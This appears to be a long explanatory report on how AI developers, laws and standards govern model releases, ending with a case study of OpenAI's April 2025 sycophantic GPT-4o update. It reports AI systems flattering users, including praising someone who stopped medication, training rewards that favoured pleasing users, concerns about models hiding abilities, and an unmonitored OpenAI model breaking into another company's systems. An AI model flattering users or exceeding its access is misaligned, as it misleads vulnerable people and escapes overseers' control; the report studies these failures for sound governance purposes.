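Anthropic used to tie fixed sets of safeguards to fixed thresholds. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood in 2025, a model that crossed certain thresholds required a set of safeguards called ASL-3. If Anthropic couldn't put them in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

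Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore no longer promises that, whatever its competitors do, it will bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level.

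The main evidence now comes in Risk Reports, which cover Anthropic's models as they stand at publication. Each report has to explain what the models can do, how they could cause catastrophic harm, how well the safeguards work, and whether Anthropic believes the benefits justify the risks. One report can cover several models, so it isn't a document for approving the release of any single model, though Anthropic also has a process for updating its assessment of individual models between reports.

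These reports are structured more like a legal argument than a list of scores. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the section on misaligned models rests on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and another is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Some of the supporting claims are tentative. The report describes it as only "somewhat unlikely" that training made these models severely and pervasively misaligned without anyone detecting it. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment.

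A developer can change a risk rating in response to evidence that no test was designed to collect. According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for the risk that models tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents involving its models. The size of the change is unclear because neither label corresponds to a stated probability.

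Under the 2025 policy, the chief executive made the final decision with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the company carries out the policy. In April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, gained new powers. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, the Trust can request an external review of a Risk Report, must approve the choice of reviewers and receives regular briefings. These powers let it scrutinize the evidence but not veto a release.

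How useful this scrutiny is depends on whether the reviewers disagree with the company and what happens when they do. METR has disagreed in part, questioning the method of a Risk Report but agreeing that the risk was low, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, finds the reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

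GovAI also defends one aspect of the rewrite, because it thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate quoted by thezvi, lists the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop among his objections to the company's conduct. Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should. In the autumn of 2026, it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The delay shows that a company can be cautious at its own discretion, but outsiders had no rule they could use to predict or demand it.

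### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind runs automated safety evaluations, and specialist teams red-team its models by hand. According to Business Standard, the documentation for its Gemini models reports content safety and advanced capabilities separately. The company's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. A model that reaches one needs a safety case before external release. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the safeguards have reduced the risk far enough. A governance body inside the company decides whether the argument is adequate, based on its own judgement of what is acceptable.

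Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, published in February 2025, uses four risk levels: low, medium, high and critical. Staff assess a model's capabilities before and after adding safeguards, then send the results and a recommendation to the executives in charge of AI governance. In the recommendation, staff must argue that the safeguards have reduced the risk to low or medium and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executives or their delegates make the final decision. The risk levels therefore limit what staff can recommend, but weighing benefits against risks still requires judgement.

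### Thresholds and judgement

A fixed threshold is most useful when everyone wants to release. The retailer's product manager had a reasonable argument for accepting $14,000 of fraud a month, and without a threshold it might have succeeded. The team instead had to improve the tool to meet the threshold, and this reduced the possible loss to a quarter of that amount.

A threshold can only affect a release decision if the team measures what it covers. Version 1 of OpenAI's framework had a Critical threshold for persuasion, but version 2 dropped it because OpenAI thought that persuasion didn't meet the criteria for tracking and that other policies could deal with it. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that society couldn't handle the most extreme persuasive abilities, and that a company has to track a risk long before it becomes a problem. OpenAI's separate governance document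 has covered harmful manipulation since May 2026, but the release thresholds in version 2 still don't, so a model could become far more persuasive without crossing any of them.

Some thresholds are precisely defined but very hard to apply. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers the automation of AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI appears to have doubled the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year, developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their algorithms, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, for an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81 times.

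No single test can measure that number. Anthropic would have to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI and decide how much of the difference AI caused. The company admitted in a stock-market filing, described in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, that it had not always noticed accelerations promptly and might fail to do so again. An earlier threshold, for automated research, was also hard to assess. Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that ruling it out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". The evidence included the survey of 16 employees.

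Chance also matters when a result is close to the limit. If the retailer's assistant had a true failure rate of 0.5%, equal to its limit of five in 1,000, it would pass about 62% of the time. An assistant with a 1% failure rate would pass about 7% of the time, but if the team could test it ten times and submit the best result, it would pass about half the time. This is another reason for the proposal to limit repeats.

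A company can also change a rule that has become inconvenient, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024, the company finished one round three days late and then extended the interval to six months. It said that the extra days had produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. Rushed tests can miss dangerous abilities, so the change may have improved safety. However, a new model could also go unexamined for longer, and Anthropic decided on the change itself after breaking the original rule.

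People using judgement can consider evidence that doesn't fit any threshold, such as the support staff's impression that the new assistant gave way to angry customers. They can also act before the evidence is complete, as OpenAI did with Astra. But they may be wrong in the direction that suits them. During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI model with no monitoring running on it broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed the lack of monitoring to the company having underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced afterwards adds about 20% to the computing cost, so the underestimate had also saved the company money.

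The two approaches work best when people can use judgement to stop a release but can't easily use it to override a failed test. In the retailer's gate, a failed blocking evaluation stops the release, but passing every evaluation doesn't guarantee approval. The head of risk could have refused because of the staff's impressions alone. A failed test can be overridden only under the exception rule, which requires a more senior person to sign.

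OpenAI's framework doesn't have this asymmetry, because its leadership can overrule the advisory group in either direction. A company could add it by requiring the board's consent to any release that the advisers oppose. This would cause some needless delays, since advisers can be too cautious and a system can fail a test by chance. Counting the exceptions would help a company judge whether the delays are acceptable. If managers ask for an exception at every second release, either the limits are too strict or the organisation no longer takes them seriously, and the company has to find out which.

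## What do laws and standards require?

OpenAI, Anthropic and the other developers largely write their own release procedures, and the law leaves most release decisions to them. As of December 2026, neither the EU AI Act nor any of the three US state laws described below requires a public authority to approve a general chatbot before release. US rules for medical devices are much stricter. Voluntary standards matter most to companies like the retailer, which most of these laws do not cover.

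### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main testing duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes two groups: stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, biometrics and access to essential services, and systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates. An assistant that issues refunds is in neither group, so the Act doesn't require the retailer to test it before release, but a tool that ranks applicants for the retailer's warehouse jobs would be high-risk.

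The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone group and 2 August 2028 for the product group, partly because the technical standards were late. Most systems on the market by then will stay exempt until someone significantly changes their design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the system safer.

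Once the duties apply, the provider (the organisation that puts the system on the market under its own name) must test the system before release, against metrics and thresholds set in advance. It must also complete a "conformity assessment", which shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. For a recruitment tool, the provider carries out this assessment itself and signs a declaration. For some other systems, an outside body must carry out the assessment.

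Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. A change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows that the Omnibus did not change this definition.

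Suppose the retailer states in its first assessment that it will retrain the recruitment tool every year on new applications, and describes the tests and limits for each new version. Retraining within that plan would not be a substantial modification. The Act says this explicitly for systems that keep learning after release, provided the technical documentation describes the changes. If the retailer instead adapted the tool to choose which staff to dismiss, it would need a new assessment, even if that took only one new line of instructions.

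Replacing the model inside the tool is a harder case. If the first assessment never mentioned a replacement, the law requires a new assessment if the new model affects compliance, for example by making the tool less accurate for older applicants. The retailer has to compare the two versions in regression tests to find out whether it does. A company that tested only substantial modifications would therefore have no reliable way to identify them.

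A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. For the systems it supervises directly, the European Commission's AI Office can also inspect premises, order access to a system, and charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company refuses to cooperate.

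The Act does not cover research and testing before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. A trial on real customers is therefore not exempt just because the company calls it a test.

One new rule already applies to systems that aren't high-risk. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers a system made for other purposes if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover.

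The rule doesn't prescribe a test, but the provider of an image generator could hardly show that its safeguards were adequate without trying to get around them. It would need to repeat any successful attack, because an attack that produces an image once in three attempts is much stronger evidence of a "reproducible" result than one that does so once in 10,000. The regulation's preamble says that the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming to check compliance. Criminal law still applies, so testers need legal advice before they try to produce illegal images.

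### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They must document how they trained and tested each model, including the test results, and keep the documents up to date. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model counts as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The retailer's fine-tuning on old support chats would take far less.

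The EU AI Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by red-teaming, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents.

The Act gives little detail on how to do this, so the EU code of practice sets out the procedure. A developer that signs its *Safety and Security Chapter* agrees to complete a full risk assessment before release, with lighter evaluations at set points during development. It must decide in advance what would make a risk acceptable, release the model only if the risks meet those criteria, and send the AI Office a report explaining why they do. Outside evaluators must take part unless the developer can't find suitable ones or the model is similar to one already shown to be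 safe.

Signatories must reassess a model in more circumstances than the rules on high-risk systems require. A signatory must update its report when it has reason to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The cause could be further training, new tools, a different use of the model or a serious incident. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market. The requirement still depends on the signatory's own judgement, because it wrote the case and decides whether a change has undermined it.

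The AI Office receives the report but doesn't have to approve it. The code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show in another way that it meets the Act's duties. Fines for breaking those duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The fines became available on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which excludes the article on these fines from the 2025 start date, so the Act's general start date applies to it.

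### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The three laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and apply to companies that develop "frontier models". The threshold for a frontier model is more than 10²⁶ calculations in training, according to IRMI, an American publisher on insurance and risk, which is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The retailer is outside all three laws because it only builds on such a model.

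The laws divide developers by size. ZwillGen explains that SB 53 defines a "large" frontier developer as one with annual gross revenue above $500 million. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. The basic report covers the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Only large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators, so a smaller developer can meet the reporting duty without publishing test results.

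Under SB 53, the duty to test comes mainly from the "frontier AI framework" that a large developer must write, publish and follow. The framework must explain how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. According to DLA Piper (2025), it must also cover the internal governance that ensures staff follow the procedures, and the risks from the developer's internal use of its models. SB 53 doesn't specify the tests, the pass marks or who approves a release. But if a developer's framework requires a model to pass a certain test before release, releasing the model without that test breaks the law.

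This makes a company's own gate enforceable, but it also rewards vague promises. Anyone can check whether a developer broke a promise to stop a release at a stated score, but it is much harder to show that a developer broke a promise to consider "all relevant evidence". The company can also change the framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 does not define a "material" change to the framework or a "substantially modified" model.

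Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the threshold for catastrophic harm as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework therefore doesn't have to include tests for harm to a single user.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that amendments to New York's law reduced the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. Large developers must still follow their published frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules, so New York could eventually define what counts as a substantial modification.

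Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law, a duty that Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls a first. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) adds that these developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their risk assessments for internal use. An auditor could discover that a company had skipped a test its framework required. But a yearly audit may come long after a release, and a company with a weak framework can pass by following it.

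| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who approves a release | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

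For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's 3% would be $600 million. The state laws probably depend more on publicity than on fines, since journalists, investors and courts can compare a company's published framework and test results with what it did.

### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a medical device can go on sale. Once it is on sale, its maker generally needs a new submission for any software change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. This rule is awkward for makers who want to retrain a device several times a year.

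A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get future changes approved along with the device. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). According to FDA slides, a plan contains a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release any change the plan covers without a new submission, provided the change passes the tests in the protocol.

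Take an invented product that flags possible bleeding in brain scans of adults. Its maker wants to retrain the software four times a year on scans from more hospitals, and submits a plan with the device:

- **Modifications.** The maker may retrain the software on new scans. The patients, the purpose and the type of model stay the same.
- **Protocol.** Each version must be tested on new scans that played no part in training, including 400 that show bleeding. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity (the share of bleeds it finds) must be at least 92%. There is a similar limit for false alarms. If a version fails, hospitals keep the old one.
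- **Impact assessment.** Retraining could make the software miss bleeds on an uncommon type of scanner, so the maker must also check the results for each type separately.

The FDA reviews the device and the plan together. The table shows what happens to three later updates, assuming that the first two meet every limit except possibly the one for sensitivity.

| Update | Bleeds found | Lower end of the interval | What the maker can do |
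|---|---|---|---|
| Add scans from five hospitals | 380 of 400 (95%) | 92.4% | Release it without a new submission |
| Add scans from a new type of scanner | 372 of 400 (93%) | 90.1% | Keep the old version in use |
| Extend the software to children | The plan doesn't cover this | – | Prepare a new submission |

The second update found 93% of the bleeds in the test, but the sample was too small to rule out a true rate below 92%. The maker can't relax the limit, because it is part of the authorised plan. The maker could retrain the software and test it again, but it would need new scans, because reusing the old ones might lead it to choose a version that happened to suit them.

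The plan saves the maker up to four submissions a year, if every retraining would otherwise have needed one. But the FDA does not see the results of each update before release. It has approved the maker's method and relies on the maker to follow it and keep accurate records. A maker breaks federal law if it sells a device with a significant change outside the plan without the required submission. The FDA can then seek to have the device seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

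The same approach would suit some changes to a language model product. The retailer's head of risk could approve a plan that lets staff update product descriptions every day, provided each update passes a fixed set of tests. The approach suits a supplier's new model much less well, because the retailer knows nothing about the change beforehand and so can't describe it in a plan. Fine-tuning is also difficult to cover, because its side effects on a chatbot are so hard to predict that the plan would have to require tests in every harm category.

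### NIST and ISO

Most organisations that build on rented models have no legal duty to test for the harms on the retailer's list, so a voluntary standard may be the only outside source of requirements they have. NIST's AI 600-1, the source of the list of twelve risks, suggests that an organisation set minimum thresholds for performance or assurance and review them in a "go/no-go" process before deployment. It also suggests a plan to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. NIST lets the organisation choose the thresholds and the approver, and sets no penalty for ignoring its advice.

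An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. The organisation has to document how it tests its AI systems and by what criteria, and confirm before deployment that each system meets the organisation's own requirements. It must repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals and when significant changes are proposed or occur. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI, and does not show that a particular chatbot passed a particular test. The standard also sets no maximum rate of harmful answers. An organisation that stops meeting the standard can lose its certificate, and perhaps also lose customers who require one.

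### AIUC-1 and its gap

AIUC-1 is a voluntary standard for AI agents, written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also has an insurance business. Requirement C002 comes closest to an approval gate. It calls for internal tests across the organisation's risk categories before deployment whenever a change to the system needs formal review or approval. Organisations must meet this requirement to get the certificate.

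The copy on myctrl.tools separates core evidence from supplementary evidence. An auditor expects to see three core records:

- test results, with the problems found and how severe each one is;
- a risk assessment of those problems, with decisions on how to reduce the risk;
- a sign-off by an accountable person, with the reasons for approval.

These can be separate documents or parts of one deployment record. The supplementary evidence could show that the release software blocks a version until it passes the tests, or that the team scanned the model and its software libraries for security flaws. Making the automatic block optional is a weakness, because without one an employee can release an unapproved edit. In May 2025, someone circumvented xAI's review process for Grok's prompts.

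C002 has a larger gap, because the organisation itself decides which changes need formal review, and so which ones it has to test. The organisation must document that choice under a companion requirement, which CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* includes in its summary of the standard. Open Cybersecurity numbers this requirement E004 and describes a change-approval policy with defined responsibilities and code signing, which adds a digital mark that shows whether anyone has altered the approved version.

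Suppose the retailer's policy requires formal review for new models and tools but treats edits to the system prompt as routine. An employee then edits the prompt to tell the assistant to match each customer's tone, and the assistant starts returning insults. The retailer has followed its policy, and C002 did not require a test of the edit. The standard lists a 12-month frequency for C002, so the next scheduled tests could be many months away. The retailer also defines its own risk categories, so it could leave out abusive replies and miss the problem even when it does test.

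In comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommended three steps for high-risk systems. The team deploying the system would show how it tested the system and what risk remains, independent staff would validate that work, and an accountable person would make a documented decision. C002 also requires an accountable person to sign, but its core evidence does not include an independent check of the tests.

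Certification can compensate for some of this. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says that AIUC runs its own technical tests for problems such as prompt injection, leaks and unsafe tool calls before the audit. But those tests cover the system only as it was when tested, and a later prompt edit could change the results. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions an audit covered. He also warns that companies can meet some of the safety requirements with documents alone, and that they choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement he compares to the one that contributed to inflated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would lose money if certified agents caused harm.

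An organisation can close most of the gap by making formal review the default for every change except those on a short exempt list, such as corrections to a shop's address. An auditor could then pick some recent changes from the system's own logs, including ones the organisation called routine, and check whether each belonged on the exempt list.

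## Why did OpenAI's tests miss GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. On 2 May, OpenAI published an account of how it had trained and tested the update and why it had released it, so outsiders can see much of what the company knew before the release.

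### The release and the rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April and finished it the next day. In its *Model Release Notes*, the company called the changes in style "subtle" and hoped users would find the model more intuitive.

Many users disliked the flattery at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how ChatGPT told a user who had mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Other replies were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) reports that ChatGPT praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to hear radio signals through the walls.

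OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend. Late on Sunday 27 April, it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported on 29 April that free users already had the earlier version back and paying users would get it later that day.

OpenAI responded fairly quickly, but the update had gone to everyone in about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A slower staged rollout could have drawn the same complaints while most people still had the old version.

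Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled ChatGPT back to an update from late March, known internally as GG, because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. GG was one of those updates, so the rollback removed only the latest increase in flattery.

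Regression tests have a similar weakness if they compare each version only with the one before. Each update can be slightly more flattering than the last and still pass. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed older version would reveal the gradual increase in flattery.

### How training may have encouraged flattery

During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates a model's responses with several reward signals. These measure things like whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave.

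The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI suspects that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, training favours the flattering reply when

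0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w, so w > 1/3

If w starts at zero and three changes each add 0.12 to it, the honest reply stays ahead with any two of them. All three together raise w to 0.36, which puts the flattering reply ahead. A team that tested each change separately would find nothing wrong, but OpenAI evaluated the combined model before release, so it had an opportunity to notice the combined effect.

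OpenAI called this explanation an early assessment. Retraining the model without each change in turn would help check it, but the company's account includes no such results. Memory may have worsened the sycophancy in some conversations, though OpenAI had no evidence that it increased sycophancy broadly. Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The system message may therefore have contributed as well as the training.

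### What the tests found

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers had made many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety.

None of the evaluations required for deployment tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't yet made them part of the release process. The omission is hard to excuse because the risk was already known. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec had an entire section on avoiding sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022.

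The safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions, such as those about suicide and health. But someone who shares a foolish plan and hopes for encouragement isn't trying to misuse the model, and may not ask a question that sounds dangerous.

The A/B tests seemed to favour the update. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one candidate, HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI took this as evidence that HH was better, but users may also prefer flattery and come back for it.

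The A/B tests were also a poor check on this update. OpenAI's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ones, so a rise in ratings could mean that the answers had become more useful or that the model had learned to please. Choosing the most popular of several candidates would favour flattery further. People may also tire of flattery that pleased them at first. In its first explanation, on 29 April, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

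The only warning came from the hands-on sessions, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some expert testers thought the update felt slightly off. OpenAI says that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a stronger warning. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told them that the team had found HH off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

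The two accounts could both be true if the team discussed sycophancy informally but didn't record it as a test finding. It still matters how clear the warning was, because a team can write prompts to test for a named fault, but reviewers can do little with a vague sense that something is wrong.

### Why OpenAI released it anyway

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back the update because of expert testers' subjective impressions, despite favourable evaluations and A/B tests. It launched the update because the users who tried the model liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

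The company had commercial reasons to trust those users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. OpenAI has not said whether this influenced the approval. Georgetown Law asked who had authorised the release and what score the update had needed, but OpenAI answered neither question in its account.

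The decision to launch the update looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the time. Testers disagree with each other, and some dislike any change in style. OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers had raised similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they had raised them before every launch, it would have been impractical to stop each one.

OpenAI could have delayed the update for a few days instead of releasing or abandoning it. In that time, it could have asked the testers for the conversations that bothered them and written a few hundred similar prompts. Running these on the old and new versions would have measured whether the behavior that bothered the testers had become more common. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention considering this.

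OpenAI therefore failed both to measure sycophancy and to give enough weight to the only evidence it had of the problem. A sycophancy evaluation alone might not have prevented the release, because OpenAI might have used it just to track progress, as it mostly did with its evaluations of hallucination and deception.

A rule to pause any release when expert testers raise unexplained concerns might have prevented the problem in April, even without a new evaluation. It would also help with faults that nobody has thought to measure. The rule would delay some good updates, but a delay of a few days is a small drawback compared with exposing hundreds of millions of people to an unexplained change.

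### What OpenAI promised

In its account of 2 May, OpenAI promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is indirect or qualitative and the A/B tests look good;
- add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
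- test some updates first with users who volunteer to give feedback, in what it called an "alpha" phase;
- evaluate more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first promise is about the decision, and most of the others are about what OpenAI measures or tells the public. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes, so most of the later evidence comes from the company itself.

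### Tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance

OpenAI did develop a sycophancy evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives GPT-4o a score of 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, 0.052, where lower is better. In a random sample of answers from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

The fall in measured sycophancy is good evidence of improvement because it appeared in real conversations as well as on fixed prompts. But this evidence is less independent than it looks, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same kind of grader produced both the reward and the test result, the model may have learned to avoid what that grader recognises as flattery, perhaps by flattering people less obviously.

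Outside testers also found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems, but unable to pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

OpenAI also repeated part of the earlier mistake with GPT-5. It had known in May that its work on emotional reliance wasn't part of the release process, but it launched GPT-5 in August before it had finished a test for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced tests for emotional reliance and for conversations with people who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. When OpenAI later ran these tests on the August model, 50.7% of its answers on emotional reliance and 27.3% of those on mental health were acceptable. An update released on 3 October scored 97.6% and 92.6%.

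Those figures exaggerate how often the August model failed in ordinary use, because OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly. Some of the improvement may also come from this choice, since a test made from one model's failures puts that model at a disadvantage.

By November, both tests were part of the review before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares the new default model with the two earlier versions. The table converts the addendum's scores to failure rates.

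| Test | August version | October version | GPT-5.1 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 31.2% | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| Mental health | 74.9% | 5.6% | 11.7% |

The October document had listed the August figure for emotional reliance as 49.3%, so the test or the way OpenAI scored it had apparently changed. Only figures from the same document are safe to compare.

On these difficult conversations, the failure rate since October roughly doubled for mental health and almost quadrupled for emotional reliance, though OpenAI described the declines in performance as slight. Early A/B measurements suggested a decline on emotional reliance and a small improvement on mental health, both with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate further.

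A/B tests have trouble detecting this kind of harm because few users are affected. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 100,000 people would include about 70 such users. If the old model responded badly to seven of them and the new model to 14 in another group of the same size, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The GPT-5.1 release doesn't clearly break OpenAI's promise to block launches on indirect evidence. The company had not said how bad the evidence had to be, and the new model was still much better than the August one. Without a published limit, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.1 met a strict standard or OpenAI released it despite a warning.

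OpenAI's later tests are better designed. For the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), OpenAI simulated long conversations in which the user reacts to the model, and checked every reply instead of only the last. It found no statistically significant decline on emotional reliance and no increase in bad responses during online experiments. But neither this card's safety results nor those for GPT-5.1 include a separate score for sycophancy. OpenAI may still run that evaluation internally, but the published results don't show whether GPT-5's improvement lasted.

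Some evidence suggests that a model's behaviour can now block its use. In September 2026, OpenAI described a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" among its protections for GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear from that description whether a model would fail the evaluation for excessive flattery.

### Announcements and later rollbacks

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about announcements. Its release notes for a voice update and for the o3-pro model in June 2025 include limitations. The notes for updates to its Instant models in February, March and May 2026 describe better tone and style but list no known limitations. On 4 February 2026, OpenAI disclosed in its release notes that a change on 10 January had unintentionally shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time in one setting. In August 2026, it published safety evaluations for an incremental update to GPT-5.6, much more than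 it did for GPT-4o in April 2025.

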